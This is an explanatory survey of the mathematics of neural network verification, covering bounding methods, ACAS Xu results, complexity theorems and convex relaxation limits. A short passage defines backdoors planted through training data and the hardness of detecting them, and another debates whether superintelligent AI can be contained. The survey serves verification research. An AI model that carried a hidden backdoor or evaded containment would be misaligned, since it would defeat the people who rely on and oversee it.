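# Mathematical foundations needed for formal verification of neural networks

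## What a proof about a neural network states, and where it can fail

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Unlike testing, a proof covers the inputs in that set that nobody tried, which matters where a single wrong answer can kill people, as in aircraft, cars or medical devices. Engineers have long used formal verification on processors and ordinary software, where a person wrote each line for a reason. In a neural network, a training procedure adjusts thousands or even billions of numbers until the network's answers fit a set of examples, and no one can readily interpret those numbers one by one. Existing proofs mostly cover small networks and modest requirements, and researchers disagree about whether proofs for the largest models need new mathematics or only better tools.

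### The network as a function, the requirement as a formula

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) define a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of constants b (the biases) and an activation function g. The layer turns an input vector x into g(Ax + b), which the next layer takes as its input. The whole network is a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, which takes n numbers and returns m numbers. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units, called a ReLU network, is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space is divided into regions and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

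Even tiny networks are hard to interpret. Bollig gives one with two inputs and three hidden units that computes exactly the larger of its inputs, because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Bollig then keeps the structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), the new network returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. These look like maximums with small errors, but we can't tell from three samples how large the error gets on other inputs.

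Verification expresses such doubts in the form "Does f(x) satisfy P for all x in a set X?" The set X and the condition P together form the specification. For Bollig's second network, X could be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10, and P could be that the output never exceeds 10.5. The answer is then no, because the pair (10, 0) gives 10.853, which makes it a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, usually search for a counterexample. Finding one refutes the property (solvers report "sat", for satisfiable), and showing that none exists proves it ("unsat").

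A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that is sound but incomplete may also return "unknown", which leaves the property undecided.

Researchers most often study local robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same for every input x within a small distance ε of a given input x₀, such as a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. Distance often means the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to ε.

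### Three procedures on one small network

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input and two hidden units, and we want to prove that its output is at most 1.5 on the interval [−1, 1]. A person can immediately see that f(x) = |x|, which never exceeds 1 on this interval, but a verifier has only the weights to work from.

Interval bound propagation is the procedure that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. At a ReLU, it replaces negative bounds with zero. In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU returns a value in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the procedure returns "unknown". Its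 bound is correct but loose, because an output of 2 would require x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time, and the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x.

A relaxation replaces the exact set of values that a unit or layer can take with a simpler, larger set. Intervals are one relaxation, and straight lines give a finer one. If the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and at least λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Both are functions of x, so one can add them before substituting any numbers. The x terms cancel and the sum is 1, so the property holds on the whole interval. CROWN, the method on which Vorobyov and Ilyushin build, applies the same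 principle to networks of many layers by composing such lines backwards from the output until the bound is a linear function of the original input.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds in each. If the interval is split at x = 0, the second unit returns zero on [0, 1], so f(x) = x there, and the first unit returns zero on [−1, 0], so f(x) = −x there. Plain intervals are then enough to give the exact range [0, 1]. For ReLU networks, splitting can make a verifier complete, because only linear constraints remain once every unit is known to be on or off. However, the number of cases can reach 2ᵏ when k units are undecided.

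The linear bound matched the split here, but it is exact only at the ends of the interval. At x = 0 the true output is 0, while the lines allow 1, and further layers can magnify that gap. If the requirement were "at most 0.9", which is false, the linear bound of 1 could neither prove nor refute it. A complete verifier would keep searching until it found a violating input such as x = 1.

Anyone can check that counterexample by running the network. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so a verifier can produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small independent program can check. For the linear proof above, the certificate only needs to contain the two lines. The checker confirms that the lines sum to 1 and that each line meets its ReLU at x = −1 and x = 1. Checking those two points is enough because a ReLU's graph never rises above the line segment joining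 two of its points.

### ACAS Xu, the standard case

Most verifiers since 2017 have been tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises whether its own aircraft should turn. The original design looks up its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for older avionics. Engineers therefore trained networks to imitate the table in about 3 MB.

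Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made the first formal check of an early prototype in *Reluplex*. The system's advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers fixed the time at nine values and the previous advice at five, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues observe that no number of simulations rules out a wrong answer between the simulated points.

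The verifier Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It writes the network as linear equations plus one condition per unit, y = max(0, x). While it looks for a counterexample, it lets some of these conditions fail and repairs them one at a time by adjusting values. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only if five repairs have not settled it. Splitting every unit in advance could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. In the runs, the deepest nesting of splits averaged between 21 and 69 units, depending on the property. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, the best general-purpose solver solved three with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

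Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that say something about flying. The times below are totals over the networks concerned.

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
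| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
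| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 6 |

A violation can come from a fault in the specification or in the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far off. The fault was therefore in the specification. Property 8 failed because the network's output differed from the table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

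These properties were easy to write for reasons particular to this case. The networks have only five inputs, each a physical quantity with a unit, so a person can give a range for each. For example, "straight ahead and approaching" becomes a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of the nose, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The table already supplied a right answer for the networks to match, and aviation experts could judge whether a rule made sense. Each property also concerns a single piece of advice, given once, so *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) classes them as simple input-output properties.

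The requirement that matters to passengers and people on the ground is that the aircraft do not collide, which depends on how both aircraft move over many successive pieces of advice. Three years after Reluplex, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* stated that no one had yet proved this for every starting position. The 2019 paper did prove safety over whole encounters, but for two open-source systems modelled on early versions of the real ones. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the early prototype's own networks together with equations of flight and concluded that they are unsafe.

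### Where a proof can fail

A verifier may take too long to decide whether a property holds. Reluplex needed fifty hours for property 6 and never finished property 7, whose input set spans every angle and almost every speed. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every instance.

Faster procedures avoid the wait by accepting looser bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some linear bounds with intervals when bounding the outputs of three handwritten-digit classifiers. The shallowest network needed no replacements, and its output bounds matched those of the full linear method to within a ten-millionth. The bounds were off by up to 5.6 in the middle network and by up to 792 in the deepest. All of them were still sound, but when a bound is off by hundreds,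 the verifier can only return "unknown".

Running a network on sample inputs guarantees nothing about the other inputs without further knowledge of how the function behaves between the samples. The number of runs can also become impossibly large. Trying ten values for each ACAS Xu input takes 100,000 runs, which is easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its specifications let all 150,528 input values vary. The number of inputs that a specification allows to vary is its effective input dimension. Trying ten values for each input here would take 10 to the power 150,528 runs.

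The property to be proved may be hard to state mathematically. Bollig gives the example of a classifier that is correct if it labels pictures of dogs as dogs and pictures of cats as cats. A proof would need a mathematical statement of when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig remarks that a person who could write one would probably not need the network. A lesser problem is that people can state some properties that a tool's input language cannot express. For example, VNN-LIB, the competition's format, could not express properties that compare two runs of the same network until its second version came out in 2026.

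Finally, the system that runs may differ from the one described in the proof. The mathematics above treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. Reluplex itself calculates with rounded numbers. Every 5,000 steps, it measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness, so the same reservation applies to every result marked "proved" in the table. A proof about a network also doesn't cover the rest of the aircraft that the public relies on.

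### New foundations or better engineering

Each of these gaps needs new foundations if a theorem shows that current methods cannot close it, or if no one has defined what closing it would mean. It needs engineering if known methods only have to become faster or better built.

ACAS Xu is an example of an engineering gap. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues now use the same ten properties as a routine benchmark of 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The animal pictures illustrate the other kind of gap, because a faster computer does not help anyone define what a dog looks like.

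A worst-case result such as NP-completeness shows that no polynomial-time method can verify every network unless P = NP. It doesn't show whether the networks people train are among the hard cases. A theorem shows that new foundations are needed only if it applies to the networks and properties someone wants to verify, or if it proves that a whole family of methods fails regardless of computing time.

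## Theorems on the cost of deciding whether a property holds

Worst-case results such as NP-completeness come from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve an instance of a problem grows with the length of the instance's description. A problem is in the class P if some program solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time at most proportional to a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube.

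A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is such a question. The evidence is a list of which units are on and which are off at the counterexample. Given that list, linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time. Verification is the reverse question, whether no counterexample exists. It is in coNP, where "no" answers have short evidence. Most researchers believe that some coNP questions have "yes" answers with no short evidence. If so, proof certificates for some networks must be very long, whichever verifier produces them.

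A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The definition of coNP-hard is the same with coNP in place of NP. A polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would give such a method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one in half a century of trying. One proves that a new problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it in polynomial time.

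### A logical formula written as a network

The usual starting point is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each made of three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) translates such a list into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause.

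The network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. A literal has the value ℓ = x, or ℓ = 1 − x if the variable is negated. Each clause has four units. Three of them compute ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), one for each literal, and the output layer adds 2/3 of each result. The fourth computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and the output layer subtracts the result.

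If all three literals are false, the first three units compute ReLU(−1/2) = 0 and the fourth computes ReLU(−1/3) = 0, so the clause contributes 0. If exactly one literal is true, its unit gives 1/2, which becomes 1/3 after the multiplication. The average of the three literals is also 1/3, so the fourth unit gives 0 and the clause contributes 1/3. With two true literals the clause contributes 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and with three it contributes 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Every true clause contributes 1/3 because subtracting the fourth unit's output removes any excess.

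A verifier must also consider inputs strictly between 0 and 1. If every variable is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, and each clause contributes 0 − (1/2 − 1/3) = −1/6. In general, ReLU(z) is at least z, so a clause contributes at most 1/3 plus the sum of (2/3)·ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) − ℓ/3 over its three literals. Each term of that sum equals −ℓ/3 when ℓ is below 1/2 and (ℓ − 1)/3 when it is above. No term is positive, so no clause can contribute more than 1/3. A clause with a positive contribution must have a literal above 1/2, and rounding the inputs makes that literal true. Rounding therefore never lowers the network's output.

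For m clauses, the largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Negating three variables in every possible combination gives eight clauses. Each assignment makes exactly one of them false, so the largest output is 7/3. Replacing one of the eight with a copy of another allows some assignment to make every clause true, so the largest output becomes 8/3. The networks for these two sets of clauses both have 32 ReLUs, but the property "the output never exceeds 2.5" is true of the first and false of the second. Trying all eight assignments settles this, but 300 variables have 2³⁰⁰ assignments. A verifier that was fast on every network could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

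### How small a hard network can be

Katz and colleagues published their NP-completeness proof alongside Reluplex in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that the problem is hard even for highly restricted shallow networks. According to Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, the earlier proofs needed either several outputs or an unlimited number of layers. They proved coNP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, over any input set that contains a ball, however small. The difficulty doesn't come from oddly shaped input sets, so they call it an intrinsic property of the ReLU layer.

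These proofs still use networks with many inputs, whereas ACAS Xu networks have five. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the computation needed depends on the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ, counting the output layer. N is the number of bits needed to write down the problem.

Their algorithm lists every region in which the network is linear and solves a linear program in each. With two inputs and ten hidden units, each unit switches on or off along a line, and ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions. A second hidden layer of ten units can divide each of these into 56 more, for up to 3,136 regions. In general, for d inputs and ℓ layers, the number of regions grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the largest number of units in a layer. Since n is at most N, the running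 time is N^((ℓ−1)d + O(1)), where the O(1) term accounts for solving the linear programs. This is polynomial when d and ℓ are fixed, but the exponent can be large. An ACAS Xu network has d = 5, ℓ = 7 and 50 units per hidden layer, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ regions.

A method much faster than enumeration on all networks is not to be expected. The exponential time hypothesis is the assumption, stronger than P ≠ NP, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Froese and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no algorithm's exponent can grow more slowly than (ℓ + d)². Enumeration's exponent, (ℓ − 1)d, matches this bound up to a constant factor. Raising both ℓ and d from 10 to 20 increases it from 90 to 380, while an exponent of ℓ + d, which the theorem rules out, would increase only from 20 to 40. The theorem still allows exponents with smaller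 constants, and it is not known whether the exponent for a fixed number of layers can be cd with c below 1.

The problem is NP-hard even with one input if the network can be arbitrarily deep, because one number can encode many choices. For example, if a formula requires three choices, each from ten options, the input 472 can stand for options 4, 7 and 2. Two ReLUs can form a step that rises from 0 to 1 just before a threshold, and the sum of nine such steps, at 100, 200 and so on up to 900, is the leading digit, 4. The next layer subtracts 400 and extracts the 7 in the same way. Extracting each digit takes one hidden layer, so a deeper network can handle more choices without more inputs. A specification with an effective input dimension of 1 can therefore be hard to decide.

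Froese and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum within any constant factor, however large. Any such approximation would reveal whether the maximum is zero or positive, which is already NP-hard to decide.

### Random noise in the weights

The translation from 3-SAT relies on weights such as 2/3 and 1/3 that fit together exactly. Training does not produce such alignments, so one might hope that the hard cases disappear when the weights change slightly. The simplex method is a precedent, since it is slow on some artificial problems but fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the worst possible instance, random noise slightly changes its numbers, and one measures the average running time over the noise.

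Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to verification. The analysis adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias, then rounds each result and limits it to the range from −2 to 2. The theorem is that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every base network, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, which most researchers think they cannot.

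The proof needs a wider gap than the one between 7/3 and 8/3. If a large formula has only one false clause, its network's maximum is 1/3 below that of a satisfiable formula, and the noise in thousands of weights could hide the difference. Håstad's theorem of 2001 provides the wider gap, because it implies that no efficient algorithm can distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true from formulas in which at most nine tenths of the clauses can be. The two maximums then differ by at least m/30, so a threshold halfway between them is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, from each. The noise can shift the output by less than 0.009m on average. Because this bound and the distance to the threshold both grow in proportion to m, the maximum stays on the correct side of the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

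The result comes from a single-author technical report of July 2026, and Soltanalian discloses substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. The base networks are worst cases, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Fast algorithms may still exist for networks that have few inputs, few undecided units, a special architecture or safety margins created by training. The theorem does rule out the explanation that the hard cases depend on exact coincidences between weights.

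### Uncertain weights and hidden triggers

Some questions about a network are harder than looking for a counterexample. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several of them by their logical form. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern planted through the training data, that forces a chosen answer whenever it appears in an input. To detect one, a verifier must decide whether there exists a trigger that works for all inputs, which puts a "for all" inside a "there exists". Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the class one level above NP when each part of the trigger comes from a finite set of values. Under standard assumptions, no tool can solve it with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier.

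The problem changes again when the weights are uncertain, as they are after radiation damage, in an attack that flips stored bits, or on analogue chips. When the weights are fixed, unknown inputs are multiplied only by constants, but uncertain weights introduce products of unknowns. For example, if an input of 1 passes through two units with weights v and w and no activation function, the output is vw. Deciding whether the output can equal 1 then means deciding whether vw = 1 has a solution within the allowed ranges of v and w.

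Such products, combined with sums, can express any system of polynomial equations and inequalities as a network question. Deciding whether such a system has a real solution is called the existential theory of the reals. This problem is at least as hard as any in NP and, most researchers believe, harder. Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is complete for the corresponding complexity class, even when each weight's range is very narrow. The networks in the proof have no ReLUs, and with fixed weights the usual questions about them are in P. A verifier built on linear constraints therefore cannot handle uncertain weights by adding more cases.

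Treating rounding exactly makes verification harder in another way. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete for networks that calculate with a fixed number of bits, when specifications can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP.

### Inputs of unlimited length

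A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own state back in at each step. The basic question about such a network is whether it accepts any sequence, which is called the emptiness problem. Bollig lists this problem as undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. If the state consists of exact numbers, a single number can hold arbitrarily many digits, and the network can use them as a computer's memory.

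Current language models are transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer layer computes a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer, which reads a text and accepts or rejects it, accepts any text at all. Many specifications reduce to this question. For example, verifying that a transformer accepts only files in which every key is followed by a value means checking whether it accepts any file that breaks this rule. How hard the question is to decide depends on the precision of the numbers and the permitted length of the text.

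| Numbers | Length of text | Deciding whether any text is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Exact | At most n, cost measured against n | NP-complete |
| Exact | At most n, cost measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |

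NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which the evidence may be exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME-hard problems are not in P, so their difficulty doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

The undecidable cases in the table use hard attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score. Practical models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers can test any polynomial condition on how often each symbol occurs in a text. Whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers is undecidable, so this ability suggests how undecidability can arise without hard attention. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports a 2026 proof by Sälzer and co-authors that emptiness is undecidable for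 two-layer softmax transformers that have no information about word order. The one-layer case is still open.

No deployed model has both exact arithmetic and texts of unlimited length. When text length and the number of bits are both bounded, a program could in principle try every input, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* proves coNP-completeness for transformers with two attention layers, finite arithmetic and bounded text length, the same class as for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For real models the obstacle is therefore computing time, and undecidability matters mainly because it rules out a general method that works for texts of every length.

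*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is hard for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory, even when the transformers use a particularly simple form of hard attention. The problem is this hard because such transformers can encode very large counters.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

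Some authors conclude from undecidability that nobody can ever verify an advanced AI system. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues this using a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. No program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and Rice showed that the same is true of every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The proof for safety uses a two-line program whose first line runs some other program and whose second calls an unsafe function. The unsafe function runs only if the other program stops, so a checker that could always predict unsafe behaviour could also decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. The paper adds that a superintelligent machine could run arbitrary programs, so its safety would depend on theirs.

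*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but engineers want to verify particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is entirely predictable, and people have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented. CSER also answers the added assumption that an AI system runs arbitrary programs by pointing out that designers could build one that doesn't.

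That assumption has some basis for language models. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of positions. The result concerns the whole class of such transformers, with unlimited room for writing. A particular trained model with limited room has finitely many possible runs, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

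The reply is right that the theorem leaves proofs about particular systems possible, but it helps less with finding them. The operating system had a proof because people wrote its code so that they could reason about it, which is not true of trained weights. CSER concedes that a system may be very hard to predict in practice even if no theorem rules out predicting it.

### What trained networks would need to have in common

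3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet programs called SAT solvers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables that arise in checking chips and software. Random formulas with only a few hundred variables can take them much longer. The usual explanation is that solvers exploit some structure in formulas from engineering, although researchers have no complete theory of what that structure is. The solvers' success doesn't contradict the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the hardest formulas.

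Results on the ACAS Xu networks suggest that trained networks can also be far from the worst case. Reluplex resolved most queries about these networks by splitting only a fraction of their units at a time. But this evidence comes from one family of small networks, and expecting the same elsewhere would require knowing which property of trained networks makes them easier to verify.

The theorems rule out some properties that might have made verification easy. Froese and colleagues note that their networks with one hidden layer have few weights per unit, all of them small, so sparse, small weights are not enough. Soltanalian's theorem shows that the absence of exact coincidences is not enough either. Verification would be easy if the output never decreased when an input increased, because its maximum over a box would be at the corner where every input is largest, and running the network once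 would give it. Input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, are partly easy. For one way of measuring distance, a polynomial-time algorithm computes the largest rate at which their output can change, but with ordinary Euclidean distance, the running time again grows steeply with the number of inputs. These restrictions also limit what a network can learn.

A less restrictive possibility is that few units are undecided on the inputs in question. With 20 undecided units, a verifier has at most about a million cases to check. Froese and colleagues state the requirement in terms of regions, which would have to be few and easy to list. They say it is unclear which natural assumption would guarantee this and whether networks trained on real data satisfy it. They suggest making verifiability part of the training process instead. The number of undecided units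 also depends on the verifier, because a loose bound can leave a unit undecided even if it is on for every input in the set.

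## Theorems on what fast bounding methods cannot prove

The fastest verifiers rely on convexity, which makes them fast but also makes their bounds loose. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and linear programming quickly finds the largest value of a linear function over a convex set with flat sides. The values that a layer of ReLUs can take usually form a set that is not convex. The smallest convex set containing it, called its convex hull, would give tighter bounds. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that computing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem. Most fast methods therefore relax each unit separately, so that the number of inequalities grows only in proportion to the number of units.

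### The triangle around one unit

CROWN bounds a ReLU y = max(0, z), whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, with one upper and one lower line. The triangle relaxation keeps the upper line but uses two lower lines at once:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three lines enclose a triangle, and no smaller convex set contains the ReLU's graph.

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l). This error is 0.5 if z ranges from −1 to 1, and 5 if z ranges from −10 to 10. Looser bounds on a unit's input therefore make its triangle larger, which loosens the bounds in the next layer.

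The function max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) shows the effect when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The difference x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although max(x, y) never exceeds 1. A deeper network can compute the largest of many numbers by comparing its running maximum with one new number at a time. If the bound before a comparison is b, the triangle raises it to b + 1/(b + 1). The bound is 1.9 for three inputs, about 2.24 for four and about 3.8 for ten, while the true maximum stays at 1.

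### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had built many verifiers on such relaxations. Some propagated linear bounds through the network, as CROWN does. Others solved a dual problem, which assigns a penalty weight to violations of each of the network's equations and gives a valid bound for any choice of weights. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that both approaches have the same limit. For ReLU networks, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the triangle for every unit, with l and u as tight as the same relaxation can make them.

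This relaxation uses the smallest convex set for each nonlinear layer taken by itself, given a separate range for each unit's input. The convex hull for the whole network can be strictly smaller than the relaxation. The limit does not apply to branch and bound, or to semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that takes more computation but can relate units within a layer.

To measure how much the best method in this class would gain, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every unit. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. One experiment measured the robust error of handwritten-digit classifiers. Robust error is the share of test images that a network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change of at most ε per pixel. Relaxations give upper bounds on this share. An exact solver with a one-hour limit gives the true value, or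 a range if it runs out of time. The networks below have two hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Training | ε | Ordinary test error | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Faster bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
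| For verification | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best triangle bound closed only 18% to 26% of the gap between the faster bound and the exact answer, so better optimization within this class of bounds would have left most of the gap open. The networks trained for verification have much smaller gaps, which shows that the looseness depends on both the network and the method. However, the one for ε = 0.3 misclassified 39% of unaltered digits.

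Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest ε that each method could prove safe, using ten images from each of two datasets. On digits, for networks not trained for verification, this ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which an attack succeeded. On small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all networks. Part of the difference may arise because the attack can miss closer counterexamples.

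### Networks that intervals bound almost exactly

Different networks can compute the same function, and the bounds depend on which one the verifier receives. For example, clipping a number to the range from 0 to 1 can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) or as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). If x lies in [0, 2], interval bound propagation gives [−1, 2] for the subtraction but the exact range [0, 1] for the nested form, because each ReLU in the nested form cuts off one side of the range.

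Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs and every tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in that set. Researchers call this interval universal approximation. It strengthens the classical theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function, because it covers the bounds as well as the outputs.

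The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it builds a network from small bumps placed over a grid of inputs and clips the result so that its interval error cannot exceed the slice's height. Only two slices can loosen each of the lower and upper bounds, so each bound is off by at most δ.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including smooth ones such as sigmoid and tanh. The constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a grid with ten values for each of the 784 pixels of a digit image has 10⁷⁸⁴ points.

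A cleverer construction could not be efficient for every function, even if it started from a network that computes the function. If a program could quickly convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, a single interval pass would approximate the original network's range. Wang and colleagues prove that approximating this range is NP-hard for any tolerance below half the width of the possible outputs. Building a provably robust network can therefore be hard even when a robust one is available.

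### Functions that no network makes exact

The interval theorem allows a small error δ, and for some simple functions no network can avoid it. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) cite a 2022 proof by Mirman and co-authors that no ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every interval. Baader and colleagues then ask which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a network for which a given relaxation gives exact bounds on every box. A function is monotone if it only rises or only falls. It is convex if its graph never rises above the straight segment between any two of its points.

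| Relaxation | Inputs | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | One | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN, fixed lower slope | One | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 |
| Triangle | One | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 |
| Several units jointly | One | Yes | Yes | Yes |
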